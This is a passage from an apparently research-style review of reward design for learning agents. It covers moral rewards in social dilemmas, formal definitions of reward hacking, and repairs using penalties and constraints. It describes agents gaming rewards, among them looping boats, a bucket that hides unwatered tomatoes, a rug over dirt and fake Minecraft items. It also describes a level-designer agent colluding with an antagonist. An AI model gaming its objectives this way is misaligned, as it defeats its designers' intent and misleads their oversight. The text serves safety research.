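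The tie under the conditional fine also showed up in the results. Against a fixed opponent that always defects, the conditional-fine agent ended in mutual defection in half of the runs, as Tennant and colleagues expected from an agent free to choose at random. The selfish learner also ended up always defecting, but it exploited the conditional-fine agent in every run. The two actions tie in both cases, so the reward cannot explain the difference, and some detail of the program is the more likely source.

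In another test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennant and colleagues kept exploration at a constant 5% and had each type of agent play a copy of itself. Conditional-fine and flat-bonus agents still learned to cooperate. Joint-payoff agents reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of the runs, because they settled on whatever they had tried early.

This happens because every entry in the table starts at 0. Under the joint payoff, even mutual defection earns 4, so the first action an agent tries looks better than the untried one. Under the flat bonus, a first defection earns nothing, and under the conditional fine, defecting on a cooperator gives a negative entry. A designer could give the joint payoff the same advantage by subtracting 6 from it in every round. The ranking of policies would not change, but every outcome except mutual cooperation would be negative, so the agent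 would keep trying alternatives (own derivation).

### Mixing two virtues

The mixture was meant to combine kindness with some of the equality agent's caution, but with equal weights the agent behaved just like one trained with the flat bonus. Tennant and colleagues then varied the weight on equality. In all three games, the agent avoided exploitation only when that weight exceeded 0.8, and at those weights it behaved like a pure equality agent.

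If equality has weight w, cooperating with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 1 − 0.6w and defecting earns w. By my calculation, the best reply to a player who always defects therefore changes from cooperating to defecting as w rises past 0.625, well below the reported value.

Exploration may explain part of the gap. At w = 0.7, cooperating is the better reply if the partner cooperates more than about 14% of the time. A selfish learner that prefers to defect cooperates at least that often through random exploration during the first 70% of training, when epsilon is above 0.29. The mixture agent then has fewer than 3,000 rounds left to unlearn cooperating (own arithmetic).

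No weight w between full kindness and full equality makes the agent cooperate with cooperators, defect on defectors and also prefer mutual cooperation by a wide margin. At w = 0.7, mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.7. Raising w protects the agent more strongly against defectors but narrows the gap between these rewards.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, keep the game's payoff and add a dislike of unequal payoffs to it. The formula comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In a game with N players, player i receives

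Uᵢ = rᵢ − a / (N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g / (N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where r is a player's payoff and each sum runs over all the other players. The term with weight a lowers the agent's reward when others earn more, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The term with weight g lowers it when the agent earns more than others, which they compare to guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1, the players' payoffs differ by 3 when only one defects. Guilt lowers T from 4 to 4 − 3g, and envy lowers S from 1 to 1 − 3a. Greed (T − R) becomes 1 − 3g, and fear (P − S) becomes 1 + 3a. A guilt weight above 1/3 therefore removes greed but leaves fear unchanged, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. The last column shows how often the partner must cooperate for cooperating to have a higher expected reward than defecting (own arithmetic).

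| Guilt weight g | Envy weight a | Greed | Fear | Resulting game | Cooperate if the partner cooperates more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Never |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Stag Hunt | 67% of the time |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Stag Hunt | 33% of the time |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 16 | Stag Hunt | 97% of the time |

Guilt alone never makes cooperation dominant, however large its weight. Envy makes cooperation less attractive in a single round because it adds to the loss from cooperating with a defector. It can help only if the agent has another way to respond to a defector, such as punishment.

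Hughes and colleagues tested both preferences in two gridworlds with five agents each, where every apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a separate field, so an agent has to leave the apples to clean the river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

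Their strongest results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. The guilt weight can be far below the threshold of 1/3 because the gridworld version applies the guilt penalty repeatedly. Agents collect apples at different moments, so the formula compares running totals instead of single rewards. Each step multiplies the old total by γλ, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and adds the new reward. An agent that has pulled ahead therefore loses a little reward to guilt at every step until its lead fades. If γλ were 0.95, the penalty for a lead of one apple over everyone else would total 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1, equal to the reward for the apple (own arithmetic).

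Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents divided the work, with two of them regularly cleaning, and collected many more apples. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for taking too much.

Hughes and colleagues explain the contrast by what an agent can learn from each signal. In Cleanup, an agent with a guilt penalty can reduce it most quickly by cleaning, which produces apples for others. Punishing an agent does not make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, the cooperative act is to hold back, and an agent is fined at the moment it fails to do so.

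Delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest removed the benefit. This suggests that the preferences work partly by turning a distant loss for the group into an immediate loss for the agent. A good shaping potential does the same, though guilt and envy also change which policy is best.

Envy led to fines that destroyed a large share of the reward the group in Harvest gained by managing the apples better. In another test, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples, without getting any of them. Only envious agents had a reason to press it. Their reward rises when the gap shrinks, whether they catch up or the other player loses, so pressing the button is correct under the reward as written.

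### Mixed populations

In two-player experiments, an agent cannot avoid a bad partner. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose their partners. Their populations had 16 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what the others had last done, picked one of them and played a single round. Each agent used neural networks instead of tables, and learned both to choose partners and to play from its own moral reward.

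The nine types were the selfish agent, four of the earlier moral types (all but the mixture) and an antisocial mirror image of each of those four. The mirror image of the flat-bonus agent, for example, earns 5 for every defection. Each of the nine populations contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, where joint-payoff or flat-bonus agents were the majority. It was about 60% where conditional-fine agents were the majority, even though those agents cooperated almost all the time. The conditional-fine agents mostly chose antisocial partners, who defected on them. The conditional-fine agents earned the lowest game payoffs of all the types.

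The agents never stopped exploring and picked a random move in 5% of games, so an agent whose policy is to cooperate still defects by accident in 2.5% of them. If its partner has just cooperated, each accident lowers its reward by 5, an average loss of 0.125 per game. If its partner has just defected, there is no such loss (own arithmetic). The reward therefore favours choosing partners who have just defected, because the norm does not apply to them. A designer could have worked this out from the reward, but probably only after thinking of partner choice, which the two-player game did not include.

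The selfish agents mostly defected in every population. They cooperated most, in close to 40% of games, where equality agents were the majority. Among joint-payoff agents, their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. Tennant and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation among equality agents to those agents' own behaviour, since they also cooperated in about 40% of games. This explanation also fits the incentives, because an equality agent does best by matching its partner, so a selfish agent gains less by defecting against it than against an agent that always cooperates.

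However, overall cooperation was lower with an equality majority than with any other prosocial majority. Selfish members had the least reason to cooperate under the rewards that produced the most cooperation in the group.

### Learning how much to share

Someone has to choose the constants in all these rewards, and the best choice varies from game to game. For example, guilt worked in Cleanup and envy worked in Harvest. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025), the agents learn the constants instead.

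Each agent keeps a fraction of its reward, puts another fraction into a pot for its team and puts the rest into a pot for the whole population. Members share each pot in proportion to the fraction of their own reward they put in. One policy chooses the agent's moves, and a second adjusts the three fractions every 96 episodes.

Unlike guilt, sharing payoffs raises a lone cooperator's reward as well as lowering the defector's. If two players put fractions p and q of their payoffs into a common pot, each player's reward moves towards the other's by k = pq / (p + q) times the difference between their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1, a lone defector then gets 4 − 3k and a lone cooperator 1 + 3k. Greed and fear both become 1 − 3k, so sharing removes both motives when k exceeds 1/3. If both players contribute the same fraction, that fraction must exceed 2/3 (own derivation).

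Tilbury and Radke tested the method in Cleanup with six agents in three teams of two. The agents began by sharing everything with everyone. Once they could adjust their fractions, they earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents with a fixed rule of sharing only within their teams earned slightly more than those that adjusted their fractions, but divided the reward less equally. In a second stage, new agents trained from scratch with the fractions that the first group had learned. They earned slightly more than the team-sharing agents and divided the reward more equally.

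This evidence is promising, but it comes from a short paper about one environment. Tilbury and Radke still picked the teams, the starting fractions and the interval between adjustments by hand. The slower policy learns from the same modified reward that it controls, but the agents cannot raise the group's total reward just by redefining it, because the pots return exactly what the agents put in. The total can rise only if the agents collect more apples.

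Anyone can still read the learned fractions, but they differ from agent to agent, and nobody chose them to express a particular norm. The designer therefore gives up some of the transparency that made hand-set rewards attractive.

### Does a prosocial reward make an agent exploitable?

Moral rewards can leave agents open to exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited four of the five moral types in every run. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt solved Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it.

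The joint payoff and the flat bonus make cooperation the dominant strategy, so the criticism is correct for both rewards, and more training will not fix the problem.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. When a joint-payoff agent cooperates with a partner that defects, the two earn 5 together, compared with 4 if both defected. A designer who cares only about the total should be satisfied with that round. But the partner is learning too. It gets 4 for defecting and would get 3 for cooperating, so the agent's cooperation teaches it to defect and keeps the pair from the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

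Other hand-set rewards do not have this weakness. An equality agent defects against a defector. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so does an agent with guilt added to its payoffs. Guilt applies only when the agent earns more than its partner, so against a defector it still earns 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Under reward sharing, an agent whose partner contributes nothing to the pot takes out everything it put in and is left with its ordinary payoffs (own derivation).

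An agent that protects itself by defecting on defectors can get stuck in mutual defection with a partner that would otherwise have cooperated. This happened to pairs of equality agents in about half their runs.

Tennant and colleagues leave open what would happen with a norm of answering defection with defection. The reward for copying the partner's last move, which makes tit-for-tat the only optimal policy, would express this norm and give a patient selfish partner a reason to cooperate. But two agents with this reward would get the same return from always cooperating, always defecting or taking turns defecting, so the designer would have to add something to make them prefer cooperation (own derivation).

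The existing experiments cannot show whether such a norm would lead a selfish learner to cooperate in practice. The selfish agent in the 2023 study defected even against a fixed tit-for-tat player, whereas Sandholm and Crites had found that Q-learners could learn the best reply to one. A fair test of a reciprocal norm would need a selfish opponent that has first learned the best reply to tit-for-tat.

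## The view that a few constants are a risky stand-in for what the designer wants

A reward function can only use what the program records. A penalty for defecting, for example, depends on code that checks the label of the agent's last move. The designer wants an agent that does not take advantage of its partner, and the label is only a stand-in for that. Critics of hand-written rewards expect a good learner to maximise the reward as written, and this worries them because a better learner is more likely to find cases where the label does not match what the designer wants.

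### A defection that the code records as cooperation

Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S of 4, 3, 2 and 1 against a partner that always cooperates. The designer wants the highest joint payoff, so the true reward is 6 if the agent cooperates and 5 if it defects. The agent trains on a proxy reward, its own payoff, which is 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. The proxy is therefore higher for the wrong action. With a fine above 1 for defecting, cooperating earns more under both rewards.

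The environment might also have a third action, which the program records as cooperation but which gives the agent the payoff for defecting. For example, two traders might agree to exchange goods, and the program might record a delivery whenever a trader prints a shipping label. An agent that prints the label and sends an empty box keeps its goods and avoids the fine. The table uses a fine of 2 (own arithmetic).

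| Action | Recorded as | Agent's payoff | Proxy reward | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect openly | Defection | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Cooperation | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Send an empty box | Cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Sending an empty box scores 4, compared with 3 for real cooperation, but lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 5. A larger fine does not help, because an agent that sends empty boxes never incurs it. A bonus for cooperating also fails, because the agent receives it for empty boxes too.

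An agent may begin by defecting openly, then learn to cooperate, and finally discover the empty box. Its proxy reward rises from 2 to 3 to 4, while the joint payoff rises from 5 to 6 and then falls back to 5. A designer who checked halfway through would see that both had risen and would have good reason to trust the proxy.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this problem. Write J for the expected return of a policy. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

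J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, as the switch from cooperating to sending empty boxes does. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement. The definition covers every switch, not only switches to the optimal policy, because learning algorithms often settle on suboptimal policies and sometimes improve suddenly.

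Whether a proxy reward is hackable depends on which policies the agent can follow. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

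If the robot can also act at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, gives a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen, every time, gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1 (own arithmetic).

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. They prove that, in every finite environment, two rewards are unhackable on this set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

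A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy collects it. If we use these counts as coordinates, each policy is a point in a space. The return under a given reward function rises steadily in one direction across this space, and the return under a reward function that ranks the policies differently rises in another direction.

On a map where height increases to the north and temperature increases to the east, a step north-west leads somewhere higher and colder. A step that raises one quantity and lowers the other exists whenever the two directions of increase differ and there is room to move. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of the space, so a learner at a point inside it can change its policy slightly in any direction. Such steps still exist among policies close to the best return, and among nearly deterministic policies, because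 those sets also contain solid regions.

A finite set of policies is a set of separate points, so two rewards can differ slightly without ranking any pair in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward there is then an unhackable proxy that does not give all the policies the same return and does not rank them exactly as the true reward does. To find one, they gradually turn the true reward into its opposite until two policies are about to swap places. At that point the two policies tie, so the ranking differs from the original, but no pair has been reversed.

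*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms the first theorem by a different proof and corrects the second by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, all the ties occur at the same moment, and the resulting proxy gives every policy the same value.

A single choice between cooperating and defecting is a case of this kind, because every policy is a probability of cooperating. Any two rewards that distinguish the actions must therefore rank all policies in the same order or in exactly the reverse order. The fine worked so well before the third action appeared because the designer only had to make the reward higher for the intended action.

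With three actions, the two rewards can match on some comparisons and differ on others. Suppose the designer can now detect empty boxes and sets a fine of 1.5 for them, while the fine for open defection is still 2. The proxy rewards are then 3 for cooperating, 2.5 for an empty box and 2 for open defection. If the agent must always take the same action, the proxy is unhackable, because the joint payoff is 5 for both kinds of defection.

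If the agent can mix actions, the proxy is hackable. An agent that defects openly 70% of the time and cooperates the rest of the time has an average proxy reward of 2.3 and an average joint payoff of 5.3. If it switches to empty boxes, the proxy reward rises to 2.5 but the joint payoff falls to 5. To rule out every such switch, the designer would have to make both fines exactly equal and greater than 1 (own derivation).

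The relevant theorem depends on the learning algorithm. A tabular Q-learner with a constant epsilon can follow only a finite number of policies, one for each way of assigning a preferred action to each state. A policy-gradient learner can assign any probabilities to actions, so the stricter theorem applies to it directly (own inference).

### Hackable rewards that do no harm

With fines of 2 and 1.5, cooperating is the best action under both rewards, so an agent that learns well will cooperate even though the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an agent is unlikely to find by pursuing the proxy.

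*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. It argues that a better definition would separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true reward, and would set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The paper also describes an unhackable proxy as one equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. This description is slightly too narrow, because potential-based shaping also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but does more than rescale the reward.

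A designer can keep the definition but apply it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it only to the optimal policy under the current proxy and a reference policy. The question is then whether optimising the proxy would leave the designer worse off than keeping the reference policy, which is closer to what a designer needs to know. The answer depends on the reference policy. In the trading example with a fine of 2 and no check on the boxes, sending empty boxes is worse than always cooperating but no worse than always defecting openly.

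Skalse and colleagues also apply the theorem to a designer who hopes to reward a narrow task without causing behaviour that conflicts with wider human values. If the narrow reward is a proxy for those values, the two are hackable under the theorem. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the policies an agent can follow or how hard it optimises, and testing a learned policy before using it.

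They rightly caution against drawing strong conclusions. The theorem shows that some harmful change of policy exists, though the harm may be very small. Experiments are needed to find out whether a learner will make that change.

### The boat race and the tomatoes

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had already built small environments to study such faults. Each environment is at most ten cells by ten, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a visible reward, and the researchers also score it with a hidden performance function that represents the true reward.

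In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track as fast as possible. It gets a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and a default reward of −1 per step. Performance is the number of clockwise laps minus the number of anticlockwise ones. But the agent can step onto an arrow tile, step back and repeat. Over 100 steps, this earns 3 on every second step and loses 1 on every step, for a total reward of 150 − 100 = 50 with no laps completed (own arithmetic).

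Leike and colleagues state that going back and forth earns the same as racing, which is what one would expect if every second tile on the track is an arrow. The reward therefore favours cheating only over an imperfect race. A boat that races but wastes a few steps bumping into walls earns less than one that goes back and forth without wasting any, so the two rewards are hackable (own derivation).

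They link the fault to the reward not being potential-based. With a potential-based reward, the agent would lose by stepping back what it gained by stepping forward. But a score that depends only on the boat's position also returns to its starting value after a full lap. Without discounting, such a reward would add up to zero over each completed lap, so the designer would still need a separate reward for completing laps (own derivation).

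In the tomato-watering task, the agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their tiles, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while performance is the number that are actually watered. In one cell, the agent has a bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered. An agent that stays there gets the maximum reward at every step, but a watered tomato has only about a 5% chance of staying wet for 100 steps (0.97¹⁰⁰, own arithmetic).

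Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In both tasks, both algorithms earned a high reward but a low performance score. The boats went back and forth instead of completing the race, and the gardeners used the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

These algorithms could not learn what the performance function measured, and Leike and colleagues expected them to fail. The results are therefore evidence about the rewards rather than the learners. They also date from 2017, and the agents used networks with two layers of 100 units. Researchers have since tried language models in the same gridworlds.

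Leike and colleagues also suggest giving faulty rewards priority in safety research, and their argument for this has held up better. An agent that copes badly with a change in its environment loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

### Sudden falls in the true reward

A few years later, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examined what happens as agents become more capable. The researchers trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments, then scored them on the true reward. The true reward dropped in five cases. In four, the change was a phase transition, an abrupt shift in behaviour as model capacity increased.

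The paper sorts the nine proxies by the kind of mistake in them. Each kind has a counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma (own examples):

- Misweighting means that the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A fine of 0.5 where the designer needs more than 1 is a mistake of this kind.
- An ontological error means that the proxy measures the right concept in the wrong way, like a shipping label that stands for a delivery.
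- An error of scope means that the proxy covers only part of the domain, as a fine would if it applied only to the first ten rounds.

The trading example suggests why the change can be abrupt. Suppose that sending an empty box takes ten correct two-way choices in a row, which random exploration gets right about once in 1,024 attempts. An agent then has about a 9% chance of finding the sequence in 100 attempts, and a more than 99.9% chance in 10,000 (own arithmetic). Under the same reward, a weak learner will therefore usually cooperate, and its behaviour gives the designer no warning that a strong one will usually cheat.

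Poor exploration produced bad behaviour in Jueng's experiment with the pits, and an observer could mistake that behaviour for gaming. In the trading example it produces good behaviour, which hides a faulty reward. Comparing the learned policy with the computed optimal one would reveal the problem in both cases.

Nine hand-built proxies are not enough to show how often capable agents exploit a faulty reward, and the true reward did not drop in four of them. More recent cases suggest that the problem persists in much larger systems.

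### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, one where the reward is given for the wrong thing and one where the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the agent get it in a way nobody intended.

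The video game CoastRunners, on which the boat race gridworld is based, belongs to the first kind. Researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

In another case, researchers rewarded teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which could grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. Like a bonus for each step towards a goal, this reward failed because the agents could undo their progress and earn the same reward again.

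The same StarCraft project provides an example of the second kind. In early experiments without the reward for damage, the agents learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. Winning was the right thing to reward, but the environment let the agents win without learning to fight.

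The researchers changed what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. The empty box is equally hard to classify. A designer could say that the fine checks the wrong variable or that the program should never have accepted an empty box as a delivery. The distinction is useful mainly because it identifies two places a designer can make a correction.

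One of the cases is directly relevant to cooperation. In the PAIRED method, one agent designs levels for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer agent and the antagonist both get more reward the more the antagonist outperforms the protagonist. This is meant to produce levels that are difficult but possible.

Researchers tried the method on a robotics task in which the designer agent could change the forces acting on the robot during an episode. The designer agent appeared to tell the two players apart. It made the task easier for the antagonist and harder for the protagonist. The designer agent and the antagonist had a shared interest, and their rewards encouraged them to cooperate, which they in effect did at the expense of the training. The researchers did not fully establish how the designer agent recognised the antagonist.

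Prior knowledge does not necessarily prevent such behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI first trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft and then rewarded it for obtaining items. A player can make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item is unusable, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned this trick, which the researchers suspected was the main reason one version of their training failed to produce even the materials for a pickaxe.

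Dharna and colleagues conclude that the broad knowledge of large pretrained models has not removed these failures and can make them worse. Their collection supports the first part of that claim well, since one clear case is enough to show that the failures still occur. It provides little evidence of how common they are, because Dharna and colleagues chose the cases for being surprising. The collection also includes successes, such as the LOLA agents that surprised the researchers who built them by learning tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

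Osei likewise objects that most of the evidence consists of cases catalogued after the fact, and builds a cleaning gridworld where the difference between proxy and true reward is known exactly from the start.

### Computing the gap before training

Defenders of hand-set rewards can reply that in a small environment the designer can check the proxy in advance, by computing the optimal policy under it and comparing that policy's true return with the best true return available. In the trading example, this calculation takes three lines and gives a gap of 1 per round. A repeated game in which the state is the last pair of moves has 16 deterministic policies, so there are 120 pairs of policies to check for a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward (own arithmetic).

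Skalse and colleagues released software that, for a given environment and set of policies, lists every ranking that some reward can produce. They found that in an environment with two states and two actions, rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four deterministic policies.

This is a good reply for matrix games, where designers have little excuse for skipping the calculation. They often skip it anyway. In the study by Booth and colleagues, more than half of the submitted reward functions were misspecified for some layouts of a small grid.

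Checking every pair of policies soon becomes impossible as the environment grows. If the state covers the last two rounds instead of one, there are 65,536 deterministic policies, and with three rounds there are about 18 billion billion. Finding the best policy under the proxy is much easier, because dynamic programming needs only one value for each action in each state, or 128 values for three rounds. But the number of states can also grow quickly. Each extra tomato doubles the number of wet and dry patterns, so 20 tomatoes have about a million patterns for each position the agent can occupy (own arithmetic). StarCraft and Minecraft have too many states to solve exactly, so the designer has to train an agent and watch what it does.

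Another limit, besides size, is that the designer has to write down the true reward to compute the gap. Leike and colleagues point out that in real applications this reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants. A designer who could write it down exactly might simply train the agent on it.

The calculation is therefore most useful when the true reward is easy to write but hard to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, a program can easily detect whether a player has completed the game, but completion is so rare that learners usually train on the score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Anyone could see from the true reward that these agents were not getting closer to completing the game.

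Finally, the designer needs a correct description of the environment. The empty box appears in the calculation only if the designer lists it as an action. A designer of the StarCraft task who assumed agents stay within the boundary would have computed a gap of zero.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result about errors in world models that parallels the theorem on rewards. It compares two descriptions of how an environment responds to actions, with the reward held fixed. If the set of policies contains a solid region, some change of policy is an improvement under one description and a loss under the other, unless the two descriptions rank all policies identically or one makes every policy equally good.

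The paper also limits how large the disagreement can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer's description misstates the probability of any outcome by at most 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If one policy earns more under the description and another earns more in the real environment, the two gaps in return cannot both exceed about 0.83. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to about 50 out of 100 (own arithmetic from the paper's formula). The same small error can therefore matter much more to an agent that plans far ahead, and a high discount factor also makes cooperation worthwhile in a repeated dilemma.

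## Whether penalties and corrections can repair a faulty reward

Most designers patch a faulty reward. They train an agent, watch what it does and then change the reward, as nearly all the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had done. Defenders say a designer can remove a fault once someone has seen it, but critics object that each patch covers only the faults already found. If the designer in the trading example starts checking for empty boxes and penalizes the agent for sending them, the agent may learn to send half-empty ones. How far the critics are right depends on what a designer must know for a repair to work.

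### A robot that hides dirt

Osei built the cleaning gridworld to measure the effect of a patch exactly. The grid has 25 cells, of which four contain dirt and one contains a disposal bin. The agent can move, vacuum up the dirt in its cell, or cover that dirt with a rug. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and disposes of it by vacuuming again at the bin. Each episode lasts 40 steps.

The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells, excluding the bin, that do not look dirty. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. Either covering a unit of dirt or picking it up raises the count by 1. The true reward counts only the units delivered to the bin, so its maximum is 4. Covering is quicker because an agent that has picked up one unit must visit the bin before it can pick up another.

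Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, and their average scores on the sensor were nearly equal. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true reward, and the one that delivered dirt averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. The agent's reward was the change in the sensor count plus potential-based shaping. After 500 episodes, its policy reached a count of 23 with a true reward of 0. It covered two units of dirt and delivered none.

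The repair penalizes gaming by subtracting 2 from the reward each time the agent covers dirt or ends an episode still carrying a unit. An agent trained this way for 800 episodes also reached a count of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

### Proxy equals true reward plus cost

Let "proxy" now mean the rise in the sensor count over an episode, and "cost" the number of gaming events. Each unit of dirt ends up in one of four ways:

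| What happens to the unit | Proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the four units therefore gives

proxy = true + cost

The repaired agent's results fit this identity. Its count rose by 3, from two deliveries and one gaming event. Since the agent covered nothing, that event must be a unit it was still carrying at the end, although Osei says the final policy does not abandon units this way. The figures for the unrepaired agent are less consistent. Osei reports a rise of 2 and a cost of 2, but a final count of 23 means a rise of 3. A third unit, picked up and never delivered, would account for the difference (own arithmetic).

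If the designer caps the cost at K events, the identity gives a lower bound:

true ≥ proxy − K

This holds in every episode, not only on average. With a cap of 1, an agent that raises the count by 4 must have delivered at least three units. But the bound does not make the agent clean, because an agent that does nothing also satisfies it.

Osei suggests enforcing the cap by ending the episode or blocking actions after K events, but did not train such an agent. Even blocking the rug completely would only guarantee true ≥ proxy − 1, because the agent could be carrying one unit at the end (own derivation).

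The identity also shows how large the penalty has to be. Without shaping or discounting, an agent with a penalty of λ per event maximises

proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost

With λ = 1, this equals the true reward. The agent never receives the true reward during training, but whoever wrote the cost signal had in effect specified it in another form (own derivation).

Discounting weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt. Osei used a gamma of 0.95, so a final penalty of 2 is worth only about 0.43 when the agent picks up a unit 30 steps before the end. The network's input also leaves out the time, so the agent cannot tell when the last step is near. Both facts may help explain the undelivered unit (own inference). Osei attributes the shortfall to the agent moving back and forth near the edges of the grid.

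### What the cleaning result leaves open

Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout, and does not claim that the repair would work on others. The repaired agent also had demonstrations as well as the penalty. Half of every training batch came from 20 episodes in which a hand-written policy cleaned honestly. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the unrepaired agent. The penalty was therefore not enough without them. Osei reports no agent trained with the demonstrations but without the penalty, so we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

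The critics' objection applies most directly to the cost signal, which Osei wrote with both exploits in mind. Suppose the agent could also sweep dirt into a corner the sensor does not cover. Each unit hidden there would raise the proxy by 1 without adding to the true reward or the cost. With u such units, the lower bound drops to proxy − K − u (own derivation), but a designer who has not thought of the corner would not know to subtract u. Osei also warns against assuming the identity holds in other environments.

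### Fixed penalties and constraints

Osei describes the repaired agent as constrained, but its penalty stays fixed throughout training. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit on the cost instead of a price for it:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. A common way to solve this is to train the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning, describes this approach as the constrained method closest to a fixed penalty. The existing uses it lists include fairness across 100 subgroups.

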